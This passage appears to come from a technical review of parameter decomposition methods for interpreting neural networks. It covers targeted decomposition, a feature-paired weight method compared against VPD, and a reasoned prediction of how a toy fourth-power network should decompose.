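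The procedure also groups only parts needed at the same token. An attention mechanism may use its query part at one word and its key part at another, so the two could always work together and never be grouped. Because grouping happens after training, VPD requires the network to keep working when either piece of a two-piece mechanism is removed alone, although only removing both together would correspond to removing the mechanism.

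### Decomposing only what a task needs

Vigouroux and Sharkey's method, from July 2026, reduces the computation required by decomposing only the mechanisms that chosen inputs use. It trains on those inputs and on ordinary data. On the chosen inputs, the subcomponents have to reproduce the output whatever share of the leftover the search for harmful masks removes. On ordinary data, the leftover always stays in place, so it can hold everything the chosen inputs don't need. The chosen inputs may use only a few directions of a matrix, so without the ordinary data, training wouldn't constrain what the subcomponents do in the other directions, and removing one would have unpredictable effects on other inputs.

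A decomposition targeted at CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, took about 7% of the computation of VPD's full decomposition of the same language model and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of these alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but broke down on other languages (2 or more). In a larger model with 12 layers, targeted decomposition found the parts that complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Exchanging the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents made the model swap the two completions, with little effect on other text. The decomposition was not trained to make such edits work, so their success is better evidence that the parts are real than reconstruction alone.

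They also ran three tests with known answers. The first used the compressed-computation model, with 3 of the 100 inputs as targets. The method found exactly three parts in the input weights, in about a fifth of the training steps that a full decomposition needed. This confirms that the method agrees with SPD, though only on nearly perpendicular inputs. The second test used the toy model with five features, two dimensions and a layer that only copies. With one target feature, the method found only the slice of the copying layer that the feature uses, and with three it recovered the whole layer.

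In the third test, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a network to copy a number using two attention layers, either of which could do it alone. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents because the importance loss rewards dropping a mechanism that has a backup. They found signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition and note that full decompositions have not solved it either.

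### Letting activations define the parts

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) describes a different method. It learns a sparse set of features that can rebuild the model's activations, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and pairs each feature with one rank-one weight component. A component is active only when its feature is active, and the active components together have to reproduce the output of the matrix they replace. Training can therefore use the error in that matrix's output, without backpropagating through the rest of the model.

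Cao and colleagues compared their new method with VPD on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. To test whether a component's examples belonged together, a language model tried to pick out an example taken from a different component. Guessing at random would score 0.20. The new method scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57 on the three models, and VPD scored 0.37, 0.20 and 0.22. On Qwen, removing the components linked to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones with the new method, and 0.9 times as selective with VPD. These results suggest that VPD may transfer poorly to large models, but Cao and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, on single matrices, with settings that VPD's developers might have tuned differently.

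The comparison measures whether components are easy to interpret and edit, not whether the original weights consist of them. Cao and colleagues left out the requirements that the components add up to the matrix and that unneeded components be removable in any combination, because neither reliably improved their scores. Their framework includes transcoders as a special case and, like them, can reproduce a matrix's outputs with components that do not add up to it. Heimersheim's matrix 5I, acting on three directions in a plane, is an example. If one feature is active at a time and only its component is switched on, the three parts 5vᵢvᵢᵀ reproduce the output perfectly, although they add up to 7.5I. The method could therefore produce three mechanisms where the weights contain only one map.

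### What the fourth-power network should decompose into

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim described their network and announced a test of parameter decomposition on it. Each of the network's 100 inputs has a codeword of five to seven of the 50 neurons. The prediction here is reasoned from the network's weights, and no experiment reported here has yet confirmed it.

The encoder is a 50-by-100 matrix, so its rank is at most 50, but it is exactly the sum of 100 rank-one parts, one for each column. Each part reads one input and writes to that input's codeword. If the input is 0, the part outputs exactly 0, so masking it doesn't change the encoder's output. On a typical sample only two inputs are nonzero, so at most about two parts are needed. Splitting the encoder by neuron also gives an exact sum, with only 50 parts, but a single positive input then needs five to seven of them.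 A method that favors few active parts should therefore split the encoder by column.

The part for a negative input should have an importance near 0 unless the input's codeword overlaps with that of a positive input. In that case, the negative input weakens the positive input's signal, so a faithful description of the network has to include the negative input's part.

The decoder can't be divided by input in the same way. Let aᵢ be the activity of the 50 neurons when input i alone is 1, and let D be the decoder. A rank-one part that handles input i by itself has to turn aᵢ into Daᵢ, so it must have the form

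(Daᵢ)rᵢᵀ, with rᵢ · aᵢ = 1

If D has its full rank of 50 and 100 such parts added up to D, the matrices aᵢrᵢᵀ would have to add up to the 50-by-50 identity matrix. The diagonal of the identity sums to 50, and the diagonals of the 100 matrices sum to the total of the products rᵢ · aᵢ. These products would therefore average 1/2 instead of 1, so the parts would supply, on average, only half of the output that each input should produce. For the three directions in a plane, the same argument gives two thirds, which is why each of Heimersheim's parts shrank from 5 to 3.3.

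That leaves the decoder as one linear map shared by all 100 functions. A method limited to rank-one parts should split it into 50 pieces, most naturally its columns, one per neuron, because a column has no effect when its neuron is off. VPD's grouping rule would probably leave these pieces separate. With 150 pieces in total, the rule would join an input's encoder column to the decoder column of one of its neurons only if α were below about 0.8 bits, because each neuron is also used for about ten other inputs.

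The following table sets out how to judge the possible results.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Encoder: about 100 parts, each matching one column in direction and length | Recovery |
| Encoder: about 50 parts, or parts that combine several inputs | Failure: the method found neurons or mixtures, not functions |
| Encoder: several parts for one input | Failure: needless splitting |
| Decoder: 50 pieces that add up to the whole map, by neuron or otherwise | Recovery |
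| Decoder: 100 parts, each said to produce one input's full output alone | Failure: such parts can't add up to the decoder |
| Decoder: 100 parts, one for each output | Depends on how the test measures error |

The last case needs a decision before anyone runs the test, because the result depends on how error is measured. Splitting the decoder by output also gives an exact sum. When one input is 1, its own output is about 0.82, and the other 99 carry interference of about 0.08 each if it is evenly spread. Keeping only the part for the active output removes the interference. This changes the output by 0.67 in squared error, as much as the squared signal, so the split fails. The change is only about 0.005 if error is measured by fourth powers, which is roughly the size of the network's own loss, so the split could pass. SPD had produced a similar split of the compressed-computation model's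 output weights when the importance loss was weighted too heavily. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that spurious splitting at such settings largely disappears if masks can't fall below zero.

This test would also rule out an explanation that is available for the language model, where interference between correct parts could explain any damage from harmful masks. Here, apart from the small effects of negative inputs, the correct parts don't interfere when they are unneeded, so even a long search for harmful masks should find only ones that do almost no damage. If it finds masks that do more, the decomposition is wrong.

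Finding the 100 columns would show that a method can find the right parts when functions share neurons and each input has its own axis. It would not show that the network computes anything, because a random 50-by-100 matrix splits in the same way. The version of the network that squeezes its 100 inputs into 50 dimensions would be harder to decompose, because the part for an absent input still picks up interference from the active ones, and harmful masks can be chosen to exploit it. But researchers would first have to find out whether that version uses codewords.
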